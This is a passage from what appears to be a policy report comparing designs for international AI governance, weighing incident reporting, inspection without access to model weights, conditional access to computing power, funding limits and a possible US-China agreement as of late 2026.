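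Chatham House's argument is strong when applied to limits on American companies but weaker when applied to incident reporting. American law can't make a Chinese developer or a Paraguayan hospital report a dangerous fault, so the United States gains when other countries accept that duty. It has also shown it will accept voluntary texts and a direct channel with China. This favours the network, the minimum agreement and any version of conditional access that Washington runs itself.

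Any government's promise of access is also weaker because private companies own the machines. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) notes that states committed in the Global Digital Compact to align their technology laws with human rights law, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

### Inspection and Chinese secrecy

In Chatham House's assessment, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies guard the same secrets. This secrecy is a serious obstacle to a US-China agreement that limits development, and to any annex that requires deep inspection of frontier models.

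Inspectors could still learn a good deal without seeing the weights of a closed model:

1. They can question it through the same interface that customers use.
2. They can run any tests they like on the models whose weights Chinese companies already publish.
3. They can estimate the size of a data centre from its chip purchases and electricity use.
4. They can compare incident reports from different countries, since a fault that appears in Asunción should also appear elsewhere.

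None of these methods reliably shows what a company is training or whether it has a stronger, unreleased model. An agreement to limit development would need that information, so the objection would apply fully to it. The outside evaluations that some Chinese companies now commission would not solve this problem, because the companies choose the evaluators.

The deal with Paraguay avoids most of this difficulty. Nobody has to inspect model weights to find out whether a hospital lost its appointments, because patients and newspapers will notice. Minor incidents are easier to hide, and no design would catch them all. Governments could still begin with incident reporting while they argue about inspection.

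### Distrust of conditions

Many developing countries prioritize access to computing power and data over making their own rules, according to Chatham House, and middle powers also fear losing access to frontier technology. They have reason to be wary of conditions on that access, because the June 2026 hold on Anthropic's models showed that a government could keep all its promises and still lose service.

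Supporters of benefit-sharing reply that it can serve the recipients' own goals. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists inclusive growth and technological self-determination among the usual motives. But an AI account that a foreign supplier can suspend does little for self-determination. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China significantly affects how AI's benefits spread, so a supplier might be more generous to a country it wants to win over than to one with greater needs.

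Better terms would reduce the distrust. A contract could require 90 days' notice before any suspension, except in an emergency, and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes while the service continues. Recipients could help write the conditions, as developing countries do in the fund that supports the Montreal Protocol. Conditions would also cause less distrust if they benefited the recipient. An incident office helps Paraguay's own patients, whereas a ban on buying Chinese equipment would mostly help American sellers.

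### Money

Lack of money weakens every design except the US-China minimum, which offers poorer countries almost nothing. The $3 billion that Guterres wanted for his fund, divided equally among 130 developing countries, would give each about $23 million, enough for roughly two years of Paraguay's computing time. In 2024 the United States announced a $100 million programme to widen access to AI, with $30 million from its aid budget and the rest from companies in funding or credits. Divided the same way, that would give each country less than $800,000.

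Governments have also resisted letting the UN control funding. Kerry and colleagues report that a draft of the Global Digital Compact proposed UN-managed funding for AI capacity-building, which the General Assembly did not support. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious in 2024.

Checking compliance costs money too, and Chatham House puts the EU's budget for implementing its AI Act at just €1 billion. An incident office is much cheaper than a regulator that tests frontier models. A few staff could receive reports, ask a hospital for its records and pass on warnings. Proponents look to cloud companies for credits to cover the computing time. Development banks could lend the rest of the money, although a country with heavy debts may sensibly refuse another loan.

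### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgements about December 2026. "Access gained" means access for countries without frontier developers.

| Design | Feasibility now | Safety gained | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework with annexes | Low: the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, and Washington opposes a larger UN role | Low at first: the annexes would not bind anyone | Low to medium: open to all, but dependent on voluntary money |
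| Access in return for standards | Medium: one supplier could start with a few contracts | Medium: losing access is a real penalty, but it falls mainly on users rather than frontier developers | Medium to high for accepted partners, none for others |
| Network of existing bodies | High: the main parts exist and need no treaty | Low to medium: warnings would spread faster, but nobody could limit a model | Medium if development banks take part, otherwise low |
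| US-China minimum, opened later | Low to medium: the two have agreed on a channel but have not shown that it works | High if they comply, because their companies build the frontier models | Low: other countries get only what the terms for later members provide |

No design rates highly on both safety and access. The US-China agreement could do the most for safety because it includes the governments that can restrain frontier developers, but those governments need little from Paraguay. Conditional access could most help the countries it accepts, but it mainly governs how those countries use AI.

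The designs can be combined, and the order matters. The network could supply a common format for incident reports fairly soon. A development bank or a group of suppliers could then make computing time conditional on using it. If Washington and Beijing adopted the same format for their own channel, a warning could pass between all three arrangements without anyone having to rewrite it. A UN framework could later gather these practices into annexes, once governments have some evidence of what works.

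A crisis could change the order. Chatham House thinks that durable AI governance may emerge only when doing nothing clearly causes more political harm than coordinating would, and Chesterman likewise believes that major changes in global institutions need a crisis. The incidents of summer 2026 partly support this view. The two powers agreed on their channel within weeks, but it offers nothing to countries that need computing power. Governments under pressure tend to deal with the immediate danger, so any link between safety and access would probably have to be prepared before a crisis.

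One wealthy government could pay for a trial without a global fund. Computing time for five countries with Paraguay's needs would cost about $55 million a year, plus the cost of their incident offices. After two years, the funder would know whether the reports arrived on time and whether anybody used them.
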